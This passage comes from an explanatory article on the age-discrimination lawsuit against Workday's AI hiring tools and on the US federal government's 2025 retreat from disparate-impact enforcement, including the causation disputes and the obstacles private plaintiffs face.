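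Workday's filings show how hard causation can be to prove. The company says that its customers enable and configure features separately, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison proves little either way, because most applications fail with or without AI. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by group, with and without the feature.

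### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, the theory on which Mobley's case depends. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

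These moves don't change Title VII itself. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and applicants can still sue on their own. The immediate loss for AI hiring tools may be smaller than it seems, because even before the order the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), though it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. But private plaintiffs first have to learn that software scored them. An applicant who receives a standard rejection can't tell that listing a women's chess club lowered her score, and without a federal agency to investigate, she has to rely on a state agency or find a lawyer willing to take the case.
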